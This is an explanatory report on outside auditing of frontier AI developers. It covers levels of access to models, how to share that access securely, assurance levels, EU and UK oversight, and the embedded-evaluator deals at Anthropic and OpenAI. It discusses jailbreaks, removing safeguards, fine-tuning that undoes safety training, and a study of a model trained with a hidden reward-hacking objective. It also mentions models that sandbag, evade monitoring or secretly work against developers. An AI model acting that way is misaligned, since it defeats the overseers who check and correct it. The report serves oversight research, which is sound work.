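Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, help an auditor understand a poor score. The model may have lacked the skill, refused the task or deliberately held back, and its trace may show which. But a trace is not a reliable record of the model's computation. Casper and colleagues point out that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. So although a trace that contains a plan to deceive is strong evidence of a problem, an innocent trace is only weak evidence that there isn't one. For the developer, the main risk of sharing traces is imitation.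 Hurel and colleagues include raw reasoning in the query data that could help a competitor copy a model or reconstruct its abilities.

### Models without safeguards, and fine-tuning

Auditors can ask for a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to turn off its filters. This lets them test what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. They can also run the same tasks with and without each layer of protection to see how much each layer contributes. If auditors test only the protected version, the system may look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

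A developer that gives an outside evaluator a model with few safeguards is handing over a tool that will help with a cyberattack if asked. A malicious evaluator could misuse it, and a careless one could leak notes on how to get past the safeguards. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice still commit to giving outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that signatories should probably do so before release too, because the security risk is similar.

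An auditor can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, to check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This test is relevant to any model that could be stolen or that customers can fine-tune. A negative result doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, because a badly configured training run may fail to bring it out. Developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that work, so auditors will get further with the company's own code and settings than by starting from scratch.

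Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, since someone could remove the safeguards or insert a backdoor. The auditor can avoid exposing customers to this danger by working on a separate copy that the developer later deletes, but someone could still steal or leak the altered copy.

### Weights and activations

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the numbers it computes from an input, change with each prompt. With access to both, an auditor can look for faults that no prompt has yet triggered and investigate why a known fault occurs.

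One method uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the internal state would alter the output. An auditor can use them to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that some attacks found this way look like gibberish, and that people writing ordinary prompts would almost never find them. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using full access to an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

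Auditors can also train a probe, a small program that detects particular information in the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. Testing with prompts can find cases of this but cannot show that it never happens. If a probe could not detect from the activations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views, auditors would have better evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to those views. The evidence would still be incomplete, because a better probe might detect what the first one missed.

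The tools for analyzing a large model's internals are still immature, and doing so thoroughly remains an open research problem. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, so most of the evidence for its value comes from open ones.

The developer's largest potential loss is the model itself. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An auditor who sees only activations and gradients has no copy of the model to leak, but may be able to use them to reconstruct parts of it.

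### Training data, internal logs and staff

An auditor can use training data to check what a model could have learned, whether the company removed dangerous material, and whether the test questions were in the data. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate how much dual-use material, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, got past their filters. An auditor could then concentrate on the subjects it covers. Auditors with access to the data can also find problems that the developer doesn't know about. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful content and child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked.

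Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had shown evaluators more than an outline of its training data. The methods for selecting and cleaning data are valuable secrets, and Hurel and colleagues see a high risk that someone could use access to the data to reconstruct a model's abilities. The data may also contain personal information.

Logs of internal use can show who ran a model inside the company, which tools and permissions it had, what it did, and whether monitoring raised an alarm. An auditor can use them to check whether the company followed its own rules. They also partly avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because they record ordinary work rather than staged tests. But they may contain customers' data, unreleased research, passwords, and records of failures the company would prefer to keep private. Charnock and colleagues wrote their list for capability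 tests, and it has no separate category for such logs. Goyal and colleagues mention deployment logs only as a possible subject for future experiments. The case for giving auditors these logs therefore rests on argument and on incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, not on measurements of how much the logs improve an audit.

Documents and interviews let an auditor ask why a company made a decision and check whether its public claims match its records. Developers can disclose this information at different levels of detail. For internal tests, the minimum is a yes-or-no statement, such as the assurance OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A fuller disclosure would explain the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. With the transcripts, an auditor can judge whether a low score reflects a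 weak model or a weak test. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power.

These records can be dangerous as well as commercially sensitive. A transcript might discuss specific pathogens, and a list of known vulnerabilities would help an attacker. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, because developers regularly hire from competitors. Interviews and document reviews also take up staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

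### Two experiments on the value of access

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues used an auditing game to test the value of deeper access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all identified the objective. The fourth, which could only use the model through an API, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite the game as direct evidence that access matters.

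The comparison is suggestive, but only one team had the limited access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. The researchers had also planted the objective through training, so the data contained traces of it, and a goal that arose by accident might leave fewer.

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison that varied access to the model's internals, the amount of data and the auditor's computing power. They trained a probe for each task in place of a human auditor and measured computing power by the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

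In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. In the manipulation task, it had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks used tiny five-input classifiers, 1,650 for fairness and 1,500 for manipulation. In the lie-detection task, the probe examined replies from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right.

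For manipulation and lies, the researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen dishonest answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Average error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with medium and large probes |
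| Manipulation | AUROC rose from about 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but not when the probe saw only the final prediction |
| Lie detection | The first hidden layer added 0.13 to AUROC, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

A fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so it makes sense that extra queries helped more than access to its internals. In the manipulation task, the false answers were plausible, and a probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it used. An auditor should therefore be wary if the developer runs the tests and passes on the answers.

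Computing power helped with the fairness task but made little difference in the other two. In the task on lies, more data made up for some of the missing access. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer raised it to 0.98. The experiment suggests that data can sometimes replace part of the access, depending on the auditor's question, whereas Charnock and colleagues had argued that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes for one another.

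The lie detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on others. For lies in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Additional access sometimes made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned features specific to the lies in their training examples.

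Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have. Their five-input classifiers were also far simpler than a frontier model, and the lie-detection task used benchmark data instead of realistic deception. A skilled person with the same resources might do better than a probe. The experiment did not test fine-tuning or access to weights or training data, so it cannot explain why the three teams succeeded in the auditing game.

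### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues group the kinds of access into three levels and set a minimum time for each, because an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. These access levels describe what the auditor sees, unlike Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
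|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, reasoning traces, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, responses of the filters | Also tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
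| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of training data, full internal reports, rules for employee access | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a release with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation. They regard AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

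Even AL1 requires more than many evaluators have received. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, although Apollo Research's planned four months at OpenAI would far exceed that.

The definitions of these levels are still unsettled. Charnock and colleagues derived them partly from their own reading of the EU code, which requires "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but place raw reasoning traces and system prompts at AL2. Casper and colleagues counted fine-tuning as close to white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat its simpler form as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see and do, because "grey-box access" alone tells readers little.

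### Giving access securely

A developer can let auditors analyse a model's internals without giving them a copy. In what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors send their analyses through a specialised API, and the developer's servers run them and return the results. The results need checking, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model. A developer can also give auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors develop their tests on these and submit them to run on the real versions.

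Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors unrestricted access in a secure room at the developer's premises. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Auditors in a secure room can work more flexibly than through an API, and the weights stay on site. But the company has to host them, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether, without some outside legal backing, it could enforce security rules on visitors as reliably as on its own employees.

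With staged disclosure, an auditor might start with summaries and request full transcripts only where something looks wrong. The developer can redact details that don't affect the conclusion, and the auditor's accounts can expire on an agreed date. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI tools could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the tool, which is a serious weakness if the developer built or configured it.

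Auditors could also run their tests in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computer hardware. Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. Some enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

The RUSI taskforce of May 2026 tried to match protections to particular risks. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, from developers, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. They compared levels of access, from simple queries up to the company's computing infrastructure, with risks such as theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit were dangers at every level, so ordinary precautions such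 as hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically matter even for black-box tests.

Hurel and colleagues recommend guarding against theft of the model with enclaves and systems from which nobody can export files, background checks on auditors, and a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards. Developers would provide the technical controls, and both sides would share responsibility for contracts and most procedures. The taskforce also wants the industry to agree on common terms for access, set shared security standards, and revise its risk ratings as real incidents accumulate. Google supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues say the views are their own. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and the severity ratings are only indicative. Many of their examples come from other settings, such as a theft of customer data through a sales chatbot.

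Some of the recommended controls could weaken an audit. Hurel and colleagues suggest that companies log auditors' sessions and review the pattern of their queries. This would help detect theft, but the logs would also show the developer how the auditor tests the model. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. To reduce this risk, a separate security team could review the logs and keep them from the people who train the model.

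Developers and auditors will also disagree about individual requests, and an auditor may be unable to judge whether a claim of trade secrecy is justified. Casper and colleagues propose a process for adjudicating a developer's objections to specific requests, so that one sensitive item doesn't become a reason to withhold everything else.

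## How an outside audit could be organised

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an audit report how firm a conclusion the auditor's evidence can support. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, spends longer and takes less on trust. The level describes the auditor's confidence and is not a safety grade, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

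The levels don't specify who appoints the auditor, who can force a company to cooperate, or what happens after a bad report. Governments and companies have tried or proposed several arrangements.

### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels partly to guard against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. The audited chatbot may be safer than a model that only staff use, or the developer may loosen a filter the week after the test. Safe parts can also become dangerous in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat causes harm inside an agent that takes a long series of actions. A company can protect its public product from hackers but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from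 at least two frontier developers.

### The four levels

An AAL-1 audit gives "limited assurance" about one system and typically takes between a few weeks and a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API, sees word probabilities and reasoning traces, and can switch the safety filters on and off. They also read an organisation chart and a limited set of internal documents, and interview key staff about who reports to whom. For most other things, including how the company trained the model, they rely on its written statements. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not a system the company had failed to mention. As an example of a suitable conclusion, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API,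 that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They guess that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

AAL-1 was described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, which only some very recent assessments had reached. In one of these, the review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, all of which came from Anthropic. Under the standards of some other industries, work at this level would not count as an audit.

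AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months at least and covers some of the company's general practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor still reads what the company provides but bases the conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, test the model with all safeguards removed, and check whether it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. They compare statistical signatures to check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They also examine samples of logs, records of computing use and the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor can discover negligence or cherry-picked test results. They might conclude that they had reproduced the company's tests and that it had followed its release procedure for a particular launch. They still have to assume that the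 samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The estimated cost is $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors standardised their methods.

At AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditor has white-box access to every model, sees internal messages about safety, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. They also track how the company uses its computing power, because an unexplained gap could point to a hidden training run. This would let them state that the company had done no undisclosed training above an agreed size. They would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, and readers would have to trust that at least one auditor was honest and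 competent. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4, "very high assurance", is meant for sceptics. Several teams that share no dependencies would check the company continuously, inspect its buildings at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The chips would have to generate proof of what computations they had run, and the auditors would take some apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for purposes such as checking that the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Even these checks could miss a completely new method of evasion.

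The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible because they depend on tools and institutions that don't exist in the necessary form. Reliably accounting for a large company's computing power is technically difficult, and nobody has an established way to verify all of a developer's activity through its hardware. AAL-3 would also require accredited auditors paid by someone other than the audited company, and a supervisory body that reads the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon, and they labelled both dates uncertain.

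### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims, "We never use a model above our risk threshold inside the company without safeguards." To check this, an auditor needs a complete list of the company's models, a reliable way to tell which ones exceed the threshold, and evidence that the safeguards were on whenever the company used those models internally. The definitions of the four levels suggest roughly what an auditor could do.

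| Level | How the auditor checks the claim | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one model, reads the policy, gets a written statement about the other models | The test and the documents don't contradict the claim |
| AAL-2 | Takes the company's list of models, repeats some threshold tests, examines a sample of internal uses | Safeguards were on in the sampled uses during the months under review |
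| AAL-3 | Compares the list with records of all computing use, monitors internal use continuously | No model above an agreed size ran without safeguards, provided the monitoring works |
| AAL-4 | Verifies computing use through the hardware, makes surprise inspections | The claim holds even if the company tried to hide a model, unless it used an unknown method |

The word "never" makes the claim hard to verify from a sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 internal deployments and five of them lack safeguards. An auditor who examines 100 at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five, because each has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample and 0.9^5 is about 0.59. If the company has left a model off the list, even a large sample from that list can't include it. An auditor therefore gains more from an independent way to find every model than from extra checks on the models the company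 has declared.

A developer could also set its threshold so high that no model reaches it. The claim would then be true at all four levels, but the public would learn nothing about safety from it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge a company's practices against outside standards as well as verify its statements.

### Who holds the power in each design

A government institute, a private firm or a team working in an AI company's offices could in principle carry out the same technical audit of that company. These arrangements differ in who can insist on the audit and act on its results.

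| Design | Who appoints the auditor | Who can compel access | Who sees the full findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing, as in Britain | The government institute does the work, with the developer's consent | Nobody | The institute and the developer | The developer decides what to fix |
| Private auditors under a public supervisor | Usually the developer, from a list of accredited firms | A regulator, if the law provides for it | The developer's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator | An unfavourable report, plus whatever penalties the law provides |
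| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Nobody | The evaluators and the developer | Publication, possibly with redactions |
| EU rules | The developer, although the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission | The developer and the EU's AI Office | The Commission can order changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |

### Government testing in Britain

UK AISI has always tested models under agreements that OpenAI calls voluntary, and no British law has let it demand a model or stop a release. In November 2024 it published a joint evaluation with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level.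 When testers used jailbreaks, it gave answers that it should have withheld. Anthropic released the model before the institutes published these results.

A government institute doesn't need the developer's fees and can employ people with security clearances. Both are advantages in tests for biological or cyber risks. But like a private evaluator, the institute needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. The institute has still found faults, which suggests that this dependence hasn't prevented useful work. The arrangement would be much weaker with a developer that had something serious to hide, because it could decline to take part.

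### Private auditors under a public supervisor

An outside audit could combine private auditors with public authority, as American accounting does. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company still chooses and pays its own accounting firm, through a committee of its board. The PCAOB sets standards for these firms, inspects their work and can penalise them, under the supervision of the federal securities regulator.

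Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would have the final say over its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The body would mainly oversee auditors, so it would not by itself give anyone power over a developer that refused to cooperate or ignored a bad report.

In accounting, an auditor who can't get enough evidence can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. That is a serious threat because listed companies must publish audited accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors similarly draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, with independent mediators to settle disputes. The threat would be weaker where no law, customer or insurer required a clean report. They also propose that the full report go to the company's board and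 executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, has promoted a related design since June 2025. Governments would license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on revenue from large AI companies and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The idea has since appeared in a federal bill and state laws, including two in California.

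A licence or a supervisor would reduce this danger but not remove it, because a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on the approved list. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to make that harder and want research into other ways to pay auditors. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on AVERI's launch, points out that the plan doesn't settle who would perform the audits or on what basis, and argues that the companies under audit should not fund them.

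### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these arrangements in which a public authority can already demand access to a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers have to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets them run the evaluations themselves.

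Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable reference model. It may also skip it if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

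Both exceptions are reasonable, since retesting a minor update would waste scarce expertise and a company may be unable to find evaluators. But the developer makes the initial judgement in each case, and the exception for a failed search could matter a good deal in a field with only a few hundred specialists. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, though it remains subject to the Act.

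The Commission has stronger powers. If it can't get enough information from a developer, or suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to take effect in August 2026.

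The European Commission's AI Office needs skilled people, and it draws on some of the same experts as other oversight bodies. METR, for example, gives the office technical assistance, also works with UK AISI, and depends on AI companies for access to their models.

### Embedded evaluators: the pledges

American developers are instead trying a design that gives outsiders deep access but no legal powers. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for slowing AI development that starts with embedded evaluators. They would have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express. Altman made a matching pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic and OpenAI then sought more control over publication in their talks with evaluators.

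Anthropic compares embedding outside evaluators in an AI company to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company considers the parallel imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't choose them or send them away, while embedded evaluators are at an AI company by invitation.

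### What Anthropic has started

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The company said that embedded evaluators in general would be able to watch models develop during training, follow release decisions, talk to employees and report incidents. It admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

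METR gained deeper access before Faculty did. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will try to share such details when they really matter. The team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

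Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the hidden text.

Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV reports that every partnership except METR's was at an early stage, including the one with Accenture.

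Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, so that partnership fits the principle less well than the one with METR, which involves no fee.

### What OpenAI has signed

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November divide the work by subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

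Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It plans to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the agreement limits Apollo to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others.

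METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, monitoring data and records of the model's behaviour. In November, there was only preliminary agreement on a further METR exercise to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

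Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but work done mainly for the developer does little to inform the public, even if Goodfire publishes some of what it learns.

Assessors, unlike employees, cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, Von Arx said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She considers conversations with staff important because they reveal what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

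Apollo's four months are long enough for an AAL-2 audit, and the records it will see go beyond those in an ordinary AAL-1 audit. Its claim about internal use also resembles the claim about safeguards in the example above. But an auditor limited to agreed models and periods can't say that no model anywhere in the company has misbehaved. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to follow unexpected evidence, but it lacks the unrestricted authority that AAL-3 requires. At both companies, the outsiders' access depends on an agreement with the developer they are examining.

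## Contracts, secrecy and legal risk

An outside evaluator signs a contract with the developer before testing begins. The contract sets out what the evaluator may examine, how long the work will last, what must stay secret, and who reads the report before publication. Any of these terms can change what the public learns, even if nobody alters the evaluator's conclusions. Researchers who work without an invitation avoid such contracts but face account bans and possible lawsuits. Employees who want to warn outsiders have their own confidentiality agreements.

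### What an invited evaluator agrees to

Suppose an unreleased model switches off its own monitoring in 2% of long tasks. Whether the public hears about this depends first on the scope of the outside evaluator's work, because an evaluator hired to study something else might never run those tasks. OpenAI describes its tests with outside laboratories as open-ended, with each team using its own methods, but each team studies a particular capability or risk. Its November 2026 agreements also set limits. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI said that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. When the scope is narrow, readers can make the mistake Desai described and take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

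According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes. Security researchers follow a similar custom, often with a 90-day deadline, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before the company has repaired it. But if an assessor finds a fault in March, the developer releases the model in April and the waiting period ends in June, customers will use the model for two months without knowing about the fault.

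Confidentiality clauses can give the developer a say over what an evaluator's report includes. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, The Indian Express reported. If the contract defines confidential information as everything non-public that the evaluator learns, the developer can block any passage based on inside access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. It wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

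Some contracts require the developer's approval of the whole report before publication. Anthropic applies this rule to evaluators in its lowest tier of access. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, seven favourable and three not, and approves all seven favourable reports but only one of the others. The public then sees eight accurate reports, of which seven (88%) are favourable, although the true share was 70%.

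A developer usually sees a draft of the evaluator's report, even without a right to approve it. The developer can then correct mistakes and point out details that would help an attacker. It can also argue for a milder tone or a different emphasis, and the evaluator may agree because such changes leave the finding intact.

Redaction removes evidence more often than conclusions. According to Apollo Research's summary of its terms with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a redaction affects its conclusions. For example, the public might read that a model sometimes evades monitoring but not see the transcripts that show how. Other researchers then couldn't check the claim or look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

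An evaluator can reduce this problem by reading the full text and commenting on the redactions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's (2026) review discusses the redactions in the public version. But a report without redactions can still be hard to check. When METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated AI research, Anthropic didn't ask it to comment on any specific redactions, but the analysis relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its judgement.

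Two terms in the OpenAI agreements could keep whole findings out of public reports. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The discovery about switched-off monitoring would therefore go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report. To its credit, Transluce announced this restriction before it started work.

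The other term concerns conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. The confirmation rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but the contact rule is harder to defend because an employee with a serious complaint may not want the employer to know about it.

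Finally, the developer can decline to renew the contract, and this possibility can influence evaluators even if the developer never threatens it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted the Hugging Face report. The prospect of more access can have a similar effect. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the group finishes its current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand its access and rights.

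### The publication dispute of October 2026

In September, Amodei and OpenAI both promised that evaluators would have editorial independence. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account, carried by The Indian Express, relied mainly on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies feared that evaluators' reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take valuable information to rivals.

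One of them described two further measures under discussion. Company employees would observe the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Both measures would help prevent leaks. But an observer would see how the evaluators test the models, and staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague. A ban on simultaneous work would be a serious restriction in a field with so few specialists. If it applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, it could also prevent cross-company comparisons like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

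Both sources said that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. A week later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that gives the company no veto over METR's findings. Reuters doesn't establish why Anthropic's position changed.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while establishing a working relationship with them. Anthropic thus disputed how widely the controls applied but confirmed that they existed for new firms. The three tiers it announced on 15 October follow the same pattern.

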